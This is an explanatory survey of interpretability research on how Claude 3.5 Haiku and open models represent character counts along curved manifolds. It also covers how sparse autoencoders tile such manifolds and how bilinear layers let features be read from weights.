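Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters mainly in its attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of vectors from that token and earlier ones. Its QK matrices determine the weights, which add up to one, and its OV matrices determine the vector each token contributes.

An average is an awkward tool for counting, because the average length of some tokens does not depend on how many there are. The newline at the start of the line provides a way round this. The archival version of the study (2026) describes a toy head that gives every token since the newline a small weight α and leaves the rest of the weight on the newline. If the newline contributes nothing and each other token contributes a fixed vector v times its length l, then after j tokens the output is

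α(l₁ + l₂ + … + lⱼ)v

With α = 0.05 and tokens of 4, 5, 3 and 6 characters, this gives 0.9v. The attention weight on the newline reaches zero after 1/α tokens, here 20, so longer lines need more heads. The output also lies on a straight ray, whatever the character count.

The heads in Haiku are less exact. One head in the first layer (layer 0) attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and its output then favours character counts of 5 to 20. Once the head no longer attends to the newline, the line must be about eight tokens long, so its default output corresponds to a count of about 40. It adjusts this down if the tokens it is averaging are short and up if they are long. The head interpolates between these two stages.

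Other heads in layer 0 make the same transition at different distances from the newline. Each head writes nearly along a single ray, but the rays point in different directions and the contributions change over different stretches of the line, so their sum traces a curve. The heads in layer 1 repeat the process with layer 0's estimate as an additional input. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the count from five heads in layer 0 with an R² of 0.93, and from eleven heads in the first two layers with 0.97. They left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention had about four times as much effect on the count.

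### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 recovers the character count with an R² of 0.985. Such a probe works whenever the activations increase with the count along some direction, even if they also vary in other directions, so this result does not show that the model stores the count along only one direction. The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three they form a more complicated twist. The curve's intrinsic dimension is therefore one, while its embedding dimension is about six.

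Neighbouring counts on a straight line would be hard to distinguish. If neighbours must be a distance δ apart to stand out from the noise, then counts 1 and 150 are 149δ apart, so some activations must be very long. Transformer layers also rescale their inputs to a standard length, which removes much of the separation between points far out on the line. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this problem but take up 150 dimensions.

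A curve that ripples through a few dimensions is a compromise, as a small example shows. Place the count n on a circle of radius one at the angle θ = 2πn/150. Neighbouring counts are then about 0.042 apart. Now add a second circle that turns three times as fast, and scale the result back to length one:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√2

The distance between neighbouring counts rises to about 0.094, although no vector has become longer. The fast circle alone would separate neighbours even further, but it would put counts 25, 75 and 125 at the same point, which the slow circle prevents.

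In this example, two counts that differ by an angle φ have a cosine similarity of (cos φ + cos 3φ)/2, which is −0.25 for counts 25 characters apart and +0.25 for counts 50 characters apart. The ripples therefore make similarity fall below zero and rise again as the gap grows, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They found it in the average activations, the probes and the atoms of the count latents.

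They also derive ringing from an ideal arrangement, in which each point on a circle is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all others. This arrangement needs as many dimensions as there are points. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the main eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, which are sines and cosines, as for the weekday co-occurrences. Dropping the other eigenvectors produces the ringing. On the real count curve, sines and cosines explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. In a simulation, points on a sphere that attracted their neighbours and repelled all other points settled into a rippled curve.

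Gurnee and colleagues call such curves optimal, but they are optimal only relative to the pattern of similarities chosen as the ideal. The account still seems to fit the character count better than theories based on word statistics. No word means "42 characters into the line", so there are no co-occurrences of count words to explain the curve. The count is more like the value-coding features of Prieto and colleagues, which a network stores because its task requires them.

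### Detecting the end of the line

Haiku also represents line width on a curve, and it stores the width at newline tokens. To compute how much space is left, it has to compare the width stored at an earlier newline with the character count at the current token. Attention heads can do this because the attention weight between two tokens depends on an inner product of their activations, after the QK matrices have transformed both.

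Suppose that a circle represents both quantities, with the angle ωi for a count of i and ωk for a width of k. A head that first rotates the count by a further angle ωε has the inner product

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

This inner product is largest when ε characters are left, whatever the line width. If the count and the width were each represented by a single number, the inner product would be a multiple of ik, which grows with both and has no peak near the end of the line. The comparison therefore requires a curve that spans more than one dimension. A linear map must also be able to slide the curve along itself, which is possible for curves made of sines and cosines but not for rippled curves in general.

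Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do almost exactly this, which they call boundary heads. In the residual stream, the probe directions for a given count and for the same width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's QK matrices transform these directions, the archival version reports a maximum of about 1, and each count aligns best with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is almost full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such structure.

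The output of a single boundary head does not clearly distinguish how many characters are left in the line. The first head the researchers describe has similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model has several such heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range. Each head's output varies almost along a line, but the sum of three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the values for characters left evenly spaced along it. These two dimensions capture 92% of the variance. The researchers say that after finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted that there would be more, because a single head could not produce the curvature.

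### Comparing the space left with the next word

The model decides whether to break the line much later, at about 90% of its depth. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations there for each number of characters left in the line, i, and for each length of the next token, j. The averages for i lie along one gently curved path and those for j along another, in subspaces at nearly right angles to each other. The model should break the line when j is greater than i. If i and j were measured along straight, perpendicular directions, j − i would be a linear function of the activation, so a flat boundary would separate the cases where the model should break the line from those where it shouldn't.

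On real text, a flat boundary fitted to the averages separated places where a newline belonged from places where it didn't with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a random place with a newline scored higher than a random place without one 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's wrong predictions of the next word.

The crosscoder has latents for the same decision. Some fire only if the likely next token is too long for the line, and others fire only if it just fits. In the aluminum example, a latent of the first type has the most influence on the output of any latent in the graph, and its two main inputs are a latent for saying "aluminum" and one for the approaching boundary. This part of the account is less complete than the others because many words consist of several tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model must have some further mechanism for them.

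### Interventions and "visual illusions"

To check that the model uses the count curve, the researchers zeroed the part of the activations that lies in the curve's subspace at one early layer. Prediction became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing a subspace can also damage unrelated concepts that overlap with it, but the small effect on other predictions suggests that this was not a serious problem here.

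They then changed the count in the aluminum prompt without changing the text. In three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count from the activations of the last two tokens and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same two experiments on the two-dimensional subspace for the space left gave similar results.

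A further test changed only the prompt. The researchers had noticed that, in other documents, some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which in listings of code changes marks a place where one might want to restart the count. They inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads divided their attention between the newline and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

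They compared this with 180 other two-character strings. The original probability of a newline was 0.79, and most strings lowered it only moderately, so a newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that lowered it a lot were mostly delimiters or fragments of code, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects. Haiku also made mistakes when asked directly which of two lines was shorter. It seemed to judge the length of a line containing "@@" by the text after it.

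Gurnee and colleagues compare these failures to visual illusions in people, though they do not claim a direct analogy. The results are useful evidence because the "@@" effect is hard to predict without knowing the mechanism. But the prediction came from studying where the heads attend, and the curve played little part in it.

### Ten latents or one curve

Ten crosscoder latents also describe the count. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. The ranges overlap and widen towards the end of the line, and two or three latents are active at a time. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten latents alone, the averages closely followed the original curve, with slight kinks near the atoms. The relative strengths of the active latents locate a point on the curve between two atoms.

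Gurnee and colleagues regard latents and curves as dual descriptions of the same facts, but the description by latents takes more work to analyze. If ten latents described the count and ten more the width, a boundary head would appear as up to a hundred interactions between pairs of latents, whereas in terms of curves it is one rotation. The researchers call this extra effort a "complexity tax" on explanations by latents, which may be accurate but conceal a simpler explanation.

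The curve also has a drawback, because finding it requires knowing which variable to look for and having its value for every token. The team first tried to work without latents and made little progress. They had not thought to distinguish the character count from the line width, did not expect to find the width only at newlines, and began with probes for a single direction. An automatic search found the latents without any of this knowledge. The latents still took work to interpret, because dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines until the researchers measured their responses on the rewrapped text.

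Crosscoders of three sizes tiled the curve with latents of very similar ranges, so larger dictionaries did not simply cut it into smaller pieces. Some latents did split by context, however. Of three latents that covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, one fired at all line widths, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

### Replications in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so independent tests have to use other models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated the correlational part of the study on five model families. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the newlines, and fitted linear probes for the count at every layer. (Sinii's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), posted a month earlier, is an unfinished draft with plots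 for one model and no stated findings.)

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Layer of best probe | R² of best probe | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not given | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
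| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (range for family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Model size alone does not explain which models can do the task. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7% of the newlines correctly, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia 410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that differences in training data are the cause, but they did not test this. Probe quality does not closely match performance either. Pythia 160M has a slightly better probe than Pythia 410M but predicts far fewer newlines, and Gemma 3 4B has a poor probe although its family does well. A model can evidently store the count without using it well, and a linear probe may also miss part of a curved representation.

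The models with good probes have smooth, ordered curves like Haiku's. However, their best probes come from later layers, and their curves usually need only three components, compared with six for Haiku's. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the helix makes one turn in about 155 characters, according to T-Tech's web version of the study. That is close to the line width, but every line had the same width, so the experiment cannot separate the number of characters used from the number left. The period might also reflect the range of counts measured.

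Public SAEs for Llama and Gemma 2 contain latents that peak at different positions along the line, and the directions of the selected latents together reproduce most of the curve. The automatically generated descriptions of these latents often failed to mention position, which matches Anthropic's experience that the role of such latents is easy to miss.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also found a helix at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 96.8% of the variance in three components. Removing those three directions greatly increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. They then trained a small set of additional weights to move the activations closer to a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. This reduced the average distance between the first predicted break and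 the target width from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6.

When Todd and colleagues copied only the cleaner helix coordinates from either trained model into the original one, the error barely changed, from 13.5 to 12.9. They found the same pattern for month sums. Training on idealised number circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the improved circles into the original model gave only 37.3%. The training must therefore have changed something else as well. Llama needs the helix to break lines, but noise in the helix does not seem to be the main cause of its errors.

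Neither replication examined the boundary heads or the final comparison with the next word. Todd and colleagues do cite Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen's study of countdown tasks, which describes similar helical circuitry.

### How far the case generalises

The line-breaking study shows that a language model can use a curve at several successive steps of a computation, and that the curve's shape can affect how a step works. It gives little idea of how common this is, because Gurnee and colleagues deliberately chose a task that is frequent in training text, that Haiku does well, and for which a short program can calculate the right value at every token. Few concepts meet all these conditions. For example, there is no agreed scale for rating the politeness of every token, and without one researchers could not do the averaging that revealed the curve.

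Haiku's representations of row and column numbers in tables show the same ringing, so the geometry is not specific to line breaks, although rows and columns are also ordered and countable. The most precise interventions and most of the illusions used versions of the aluminum prompt, so the evidence for the mechanism is narrower than the number of experiments suggests. It is still unknown how Haiku determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles uncertainty about its own count.

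## What sparse autoencoders do with a manifold

Ten latents of Anthropic's crosscoder cover the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each active on its own part of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B to see whether SAEs generally represent curved concepts this way, and whether someone could find the curve from the latents without knowing what to look for. Part of the answer depends on the encoder alone, because each kind of SAE can detect only regions of certain shapes.

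### The shapes a latent can detect

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent by its receptive field, the set of activations on which it is active. In a ReLU SAE, a latent with encoder weights w and offset b is active wherever wᵀx + b > 0, which is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU only moves the boundary, so its receptive fields are half-spaces too. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active if its value is among the k largest, so its receptive field depends on the other latents. Without offsets, doubling the length of x does not change which latents are active, so the receptive field is a set of wedges that meet at the origin.

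Both shapes cut arcs out of a circle, but a ReLU latent's arc can change with the circle's radius. Take a ReLU latent that points at Wednesday, with weights of length one and an offset of −0.9. On a ring of radius one, it is active over a 52° arc centered on Wednesday, about one day wide. On a ring of radius two, the arc widens to 127°, or nearly two and a half days. A TopK latent covers the same arc at both radii. The difference matters for GPT-2 small, whose weekday ring varies in radius.

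Hindupur and colleagues tested the shapes on six round clusters of points in a plane, 60° apart and alternately at distances one and three from the origin. The three outer clusters form a triangle with the inner clusters inside it, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains an outer one. The researchers scored latents by F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls when a latent misses points in a cluster or fires on points outside it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but no more than about 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents did rather poorly on both kinds of cluster.

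TopK SAEs also have trouble when concepts differ in dimension. In a test on five clusters with dimensions from 6 to 126, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could use more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

The blog post on this work, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), says that a latent will never activate for a concept that falls outside these geometric bounds. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the half-space latents did activate on the inner clusters, but also on other clusters.

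To handle both problems, Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an SAE in which each latent detects closeness to a point in activation space, called its prototype, rather than alignment with a direction. The encoder turns the squared distances from x to all the prototypes into nonnegative values that add up to one, most of them zero. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both inner and outer clusters, and they were also the most selective on activations from the image model DINOv2.

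However, these experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues prove that prototypes cannot separate manifolds that are active together. A prototype has to lie near a whole activation, including the contributions of every other active manifold. If activations carry both a weekday and a month, the prototypes have to cover 84 combinations, whereas an SAE that adds up contributions could represent them with 19 atoms. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, while the five standard kinds of SAE each explained at least 84%.

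### Capture, shattering and dilution

A standard SAE needs at least three atoms to cover a circle of radius one around the origin. Its latent values cannot be negative, so two atoms can reach only the points in the wedge between them. Four atoms also work if they point along two perpendicular directions and their opposites.

Adding atoms lowers the ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latent values. If the atoms are evenly spaced, each point needs only the two nearest atoms. For a point midway between two atoms an angle g apart, the two latent values add up to 1/cos(g/2). This sum is 2 with three atoms, 1.41 with four, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24, so the gains soon become tiny. Extra atoms help a TopK SAE because, with enough of them, the nearest one alone approximates the point well, which frees a latent for the rest of the activation.

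Bhalla and colleagues define capture as the opposite, economical extreme. An SAE captures a manifold M at precision ε if there is one fixed set S of atoms, no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension, such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on M, where i runs over S

The same few atoms then serve the whole manifold, and their values change smoothly along it.

They call the alternatives "tiling", in which different latents serve different regions. One form is shattering, where the sets of active latents at different places on the manifold are nearly disjoint. With one latent per weekday, for example, moving around the ring would switch one latent off and the next one on. The other is dilution, where several redundant latents are active at each point and the active sets overlap heavily, but no small group accounts for the manifold. All three arrangements can reconstruct activations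 accurately, so low reconstruction error does not distinguish them. Dilution is the hardest to interpret because its latents are neither a compact set of coordinates nor clean detectors of particular values.

### A theorem about capture

When should one expect capture? Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem for a manifold in a k-dimensional flat subspace that some k atoms span exactly. Let μ be the coherence of the dictionary, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its atoms. If

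μ < 1/(2k − 1)

and the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ, then an idealised sparse decoder captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ.

The bound on coherence is necessary because a large dictionary can usually produce the same point in many ways. If no two atoms are very similar, a sufficiently sparse combination is unique, and a sparse decoder will find the right atoms. A circle has k = 2, so μ must be below 1/3, which means any two atoms must be more than 70.5° apart. For a helix the bound is 1/5, and for the six-dimensional count curve in Haiku it would be 1/11. The bound applies to the whole dictionary, so a single pair of atoms that are too similar violates it. One atom per day of the week already gives a coherence of 0.62, well above the bound of 1/3 for a circle.

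For a circle around the origin, the bound also conflicts with the nonnegative codes of an SAE. Covering the circle with nonnegative combinations of atoms in its plane takes at least three atoms. Among any three lines through a point in a plane, two meet at an angle of 60° or less, so the atoms have a coherence of at least 1/2, which violates the theorem's condition.

The theorem avoids this contradiction because it uses an idealised decoder rather than an SAE encoder. In the appendix, Bhalla and colleagues keep the trained dictionary but compute the codes by orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure picks the atom that best matches the remaining error, refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far, and repeats. The coefficients can be negative, so two perpendicular atoms are enough for a circle. They separate the dictionary from the encoder to use classical results on sparse recovery.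 The theorem is therefore about what a dictionary makes possible, and it assumes that training has already produced atoms that span the right subspace.

The effect of the sign restriction depends on where the circle lies. If its plane is a distance h from the origin and its radius is at most 0.71h, three perpendicular atoms can represent it with nonnegative values. The decoder's constant offset could also move a circle centred on the origin to such a position, but the offset applies to every token, so latents would have to cancel it wherever the concept was absent. A set of perpendicular directions and their opposites can represent the circle in any position, using two atoms per dimension. Nonnegative codes can therefore explain why an SAE uses up to twice as many atoms as the definition of capture allows, but not ten times as many.

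### Forty-eight known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues first tested these ideas on artificial data built from known manifolds. They used six variants of each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They scaled the resulting 48 manifolds to the same overall size and placed them in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents.

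To measure capture, they took the data points where a given manifold was active and chose the n atoms that best explained the manifold's true contribution. They then set all other latents to zero, decoded, and compared the result with the true contribution. An R² near 1 when n equals the manifold's embedding dimension indicates capture.

The score was highest with about four active latents and fell on either side. With too few, unrelated groups of latents shared each manifold. With many, more and more redundant latents fired on each point (dilution). But the SAEs cannot have fully captured the manifolds at the peak. The 48 shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so four active shapes need about ten latents even if latents can be negative.

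The test is also easier than it looks, because the embedding dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to 126, just below the 128 available. This is not superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' own criterion, although the randomly placed subspaces overlap. Real models presumably represent far more concepts than would fit this way.

### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

For the language model test, the researchers used activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which have 4,096 dimensions. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Of the 25 standard SAEs they list, 16 explained more than 85% of the variance, and they used only those in the main experiments.

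They also wrote or collected texts in which one concept varies, such as "They are 40 years old." for age. The nine concepts included temperature, colour, weekday, year, sentence length and political bias. In PCA plots, the years formed a helix and the colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl.

To check whether these shapes affect the model's output, they grouped the activations for a concept into bins and averaged each bin. They then shifted a base prompt's activation to a series of points along the straight line between one average and the next. As the activation moved from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. Shifts along the temperature curve had a similar effect on the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "warm".

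The steering test gives evidence that the model uses position on the manifold, but it does not test whether curved paths work better than straight ones. If the seven days form a regular ring, the midpoint of a straight step between neighbouring days is still at 90% of the radius, so the step hardly leaves the circle.

The SAEs did not capture these concepts compactly. Averaged over concepts and SAE types, the variance explained by the best n latents kept rising until n was well past the embedding dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. Some concepts may be exceptions, since a nearly straight one such as temperature should be easier to capture than a helix.

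They also plotted tuning curves, which show how a latent's value changes with the value of the concept. The name comes from neuroscience, where many neurons each respond to a limited range of a property such as edge angle, and together represent the full range. Most of the SAEs had some latents that marked the decade and others that fired on years with the same last digit.

The half-space picture may explain how this arises. If the helix turns once per decade, a boundary parallel to its axis selects the same side of every turn, and so the same final digits. A boundary across the axis separates earlier years from later ones. This code is efficient because ten latents for digits and ten for decades can identify any year in a century. But a latent that fires on every tenth year is a local detector only on the circle of digits, so "tiling" describes it loosely.

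Individual latents tended to respond to particular weekdays, and the borders between their regions had the shapes that Hindupur and colleagues predict. Bhalla and colleagues also took the top three latents for days or colours and found that projecting the original activations onto the subspace of those latents' atoms recovered the continuous shape better than decoding the latents did. An encoder can therefore break up a manifold even if the dictionary contains roughly the right subspace. Different SAEs also represented a given manifold with very similar geometry, although their individual atoms matched poorly.

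### Grouping latents by co-activation

If a manifold is spread over many latents, researchers have to find out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions. This can fail under capture, where the atoms may be perpendicular, and under tiling, where atoms for distant parts of a manifold need not be similar. Another method is to count how often latents fire together, but a latent that is nearly always active will fire together with every other latent, and two latents may be correlated only because both depend on a third.

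Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They reduce each latent to a sign sᵢ, which is +1 if the latent is active and −1 if not, and model the probability of a whole pattern of signs as

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires on its own. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be on or off together, given the state of all the others, and negative if each tends to exclude the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent given the rest.

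With only two latents, the coupling can be worked out by hand:

J = ¼ log[P(both on) · P(both off) / (P(only first on) · P(only second on))]

If two independent latents each fire on 90% of tokens, they fire together on 81%. Their coupling J is still 0, because the probabilities of both firing, neither firing, and each firing alone are 0.81, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.09. If two latents each fire on 10% of tokens but together on only 0.1%, where chance would give 1%, J is about −0.63. Neighbouring latents in a shattered manifold would exclude each other in this way.

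With thousands of latents, computing the exact probability of a pattern would require summing over every possible pattern. Bhalla and colleagues instead choose the couplings that best predict each latent from all the others, with a penalty that removes weak couplings. They then look for groups of latents that are strongly coupled, whether positively or negatively. They run PCA on each group's codes and check that a few components account for most of the variance, as expected if the group represents a manifold.

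The signs of the couplings should also indicate how an SAE represents the manifold. In Bhalla and colleagues' scheme, capture produces a small group of atoms with mostly positive couplings, shattering produces a large group with mostly negative couplings, and dilution produces a large group with a mixture. The rule for capture again seems to assume signed codes. If a ReLU SAE stores a circle with two perpendicular directions and their opposites, opposite atoms exclude each other, so two of the six couplings among the four atoms should be negative. Group size is therefore a safer indicator of capture than the signs of the couplings.

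On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds most closely when the SAEs had roughly 8 to 16 active latents, near the ten or so that four shapes require. Decoding each group separately reproduced the shapes, even outside the capture regime.

For Llama, the researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, the top three for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent fires when another does) separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity between atoms and correlation between latent values did not separate them clearly.

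This comparison is small, and it may be unfair to cosine similarity because the procedure of Engels and colleagues relies on a chain of neighbouring atoms around a ring, and three latents may leave gaps in the chain. Conditional co-activation did about as well as the Ising model, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer the Ising model, which is more complicated. The argument for using it is mainly that, in theory, it should remove indirect correlations.

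Applied to a whole BatchTopK SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a manifold the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They present this manifold as an example of how the method can suggest hypotheses, but report no steering test of it.

Bhalla and colleagues are cautious about the method as a whole. Latents that respond to several things blur the co-activation statistics, and current SAEs, which they place in the dilution regime, do not produce well-defined groups. They call such analysis "a workaround, not a solution" and would prefer methods whose basic units are geometric objects, which is also what block-sparse featurizers are designed for.

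### Can a manifold use up the dictionary?

Tiling also leaves fewer latents for other features, since an SAE has a fixed number of them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when common manifolds would take latents away from rarer features.

In their model, each latent serves a single feature, and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and has nᵢ latents, the total loss is

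Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where the nᵢ add up to the dictionary size N

An ordinary feature, which is either present or absent, needs only one latent, and a second doesn't reduce the loss. If all features are of this kind, a dictionary of N latents represents the N most common ones. For a manifold, further latents may keep reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the loss on a manifold with n latents, L(n), is proportional to n^(−β), so when β is small the loss falls slowly but keeps falling as latents are added. They also suppose that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)).

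At the optimum, one more latent must reduce the total loss equally wherever it goes. The gain from another latent for feature i is proportional to pᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)), and setting this equal for all features gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If α < β, then γ is below one, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β < α, then γ is above one, and the sum of i^(−γ) stays bounded as the number of features grows. The most common manifolds therefore take up a fixed share of the latents at any dictionary size, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times larger has latents for five times as many features.

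A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with β well below α, and all the others were ordinary. An optimal dictionary of 100 million latents found only three million features.

It is unclear whether real SAEs meet the condition β < α. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two public SAEs for Gemma 2 by how often they fire. Frequency fell with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This inference looks mistaken, because the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so the measured exponents would make α negative and the problem would disappear. A more speculative estimate, based on how quickly language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34. All these figures assume that latents or model capacity correspond to features in a simple way.

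To estimate β, they trained SAEs on single artificial manifolds. On a circle of fixed radius, ReLU SAEs divided the circle into ever finer arcs, and the loss levelled off after a few dozen latents. This is expected, because the ℓ1 totals hardly change beyond 24 atoms. On spheres in higher dimensions, the loss could keep falling up to at least 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05 for dimensions six to eight, which is low enough to cause trouble even if α is only 0.07.

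When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle, which suggests that the SAEs had learned perpendicular directions and their opposites. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the harmful regime, because the circles that Engels and colleagues found in language models vary in radius too.

The receptive fields suggest an explanation. A half-space that selects a narrow arc at one radius selects a wide arc at a larger one, so a ReLU latent cannot be a precise detector at every radius. If this explanation is right, this reassuring result may not extend to TopK SAEs, whose latents select by angle. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. The result for isolated manifolds also may not hold when many are active together, since the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues report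 in Llama does not much resemble an SAE that stops at two latents per dimension.

If tiling took up a large part of a real dictionary, many latents should have a near-duplicate. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, though these could simply duplicate one another rather than tile a manifold. For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, larger crosscoders did not divide the curve more finely. This evidence is inconclusive because a manifold that ripples through many dimensions might take up latents without producing near-duplicates, and Michaud and colleagues do not know how ripples affect scaling.

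## Bilinear layers: reading features from a network's weights

An SAE learns its latents from activations, so it can show which patterns occur in a layer but not how the network's weights produce them. The activation function between the two weight matrices of an ordinary MLP makes this hard to determine. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed switching to bilinear layers, an existing type of MLP in which every output is a quadratic form of the input. The note contains no experiments, but the polynomial methods for decomposing activations derive from it.

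### From a gated layer to a quadratic form

Many recent language models use gated linear units (GLUs) as their MLPs. A GLU multiplies its input x by two matrices, L and R, and applies an activation function σ to one of the results. It then multiplies the two results entry by entry (written ⊙) and combines the products with a third matrix, P:

y = P[(Lx) ⊙ σ(Rx)]

In SwiGLU, a version common in competitive models, σ(z) is z·sigmoid(z), a smooth relative of ReLU. A bilinear layer simply leaves out σ. If lₐ and rₐ are the weights in row a of L and R, hidden unit a then has the value

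(lₐᵀx)(rₐᵀx) = xᵀ(lₐrₐᵀ)x

Suppose we want to know which inputs produce a large output in some direction u, for example the direction that raises an image classifier's score for the digit 5. The output along u is a weighted sum of the hidden units, where the weight cₐ is entry a of Pᵀu. It is therefore a single quadratic form xᵀWx, with

W = the sum over all hidden units a of cₐ · ½(lₐrₐᵀ + rₐlₐᵀ)

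Averaging each matrix with its transpose makes W symmetric, so the output along u is a sum of the input's squared projections onto W's orthonormal eigenvectors, each weighted by its eigenvalue.

The smallest example has one hidden unit and two inputs. Let l = (1, 1) and r = (1, −1), so that the unit computes

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

The matrix lrᵀ has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), and averaging it with its transpose gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The eigenvectors lie along the two axes, with eigenvalues +1 and −1. The product of the projections onto l and r is therefore a difference of two squares, taken along directions that differ from both l and r. In general, if l and r have length one and meet at an angle φ, the eigenvalues are (cos φ + 1)/2 and (cos φ − 1)/2. A unit with l = r computes a single square, and two such units with perpendicular weights can together compute the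 quadratic form that is constant on a circle.

Sharkey argued for bilinear layers because their output can be split into terms for single features and pairs of features, and each term can be studied separately. In a ReLU layer, whether a neuron fires depends on the total of all its inputs, so one cannot in general state the effect of one input feature without knowing the others. In a bilinear layer, if the input is a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, the output along u is the sum over all i and j of aᵢaⱼdᵢᵀWdⱼ. Three active features, for example, give three terms for single features and three for pairs. Sharkey hoped that researchers could then understand how a layer constructs its features from simpler ones without listing a possibly enormous number of features.

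However, the eigenvectors may not match those simpler features, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular. If a layer adds the squares of two projections whose directions are 60° apart, the eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two directions, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. For the circle, both eigenvalues are equal, so any perpendicular pair in the plane can serve as eigenvectors, and the decomposition identifies only the plane.

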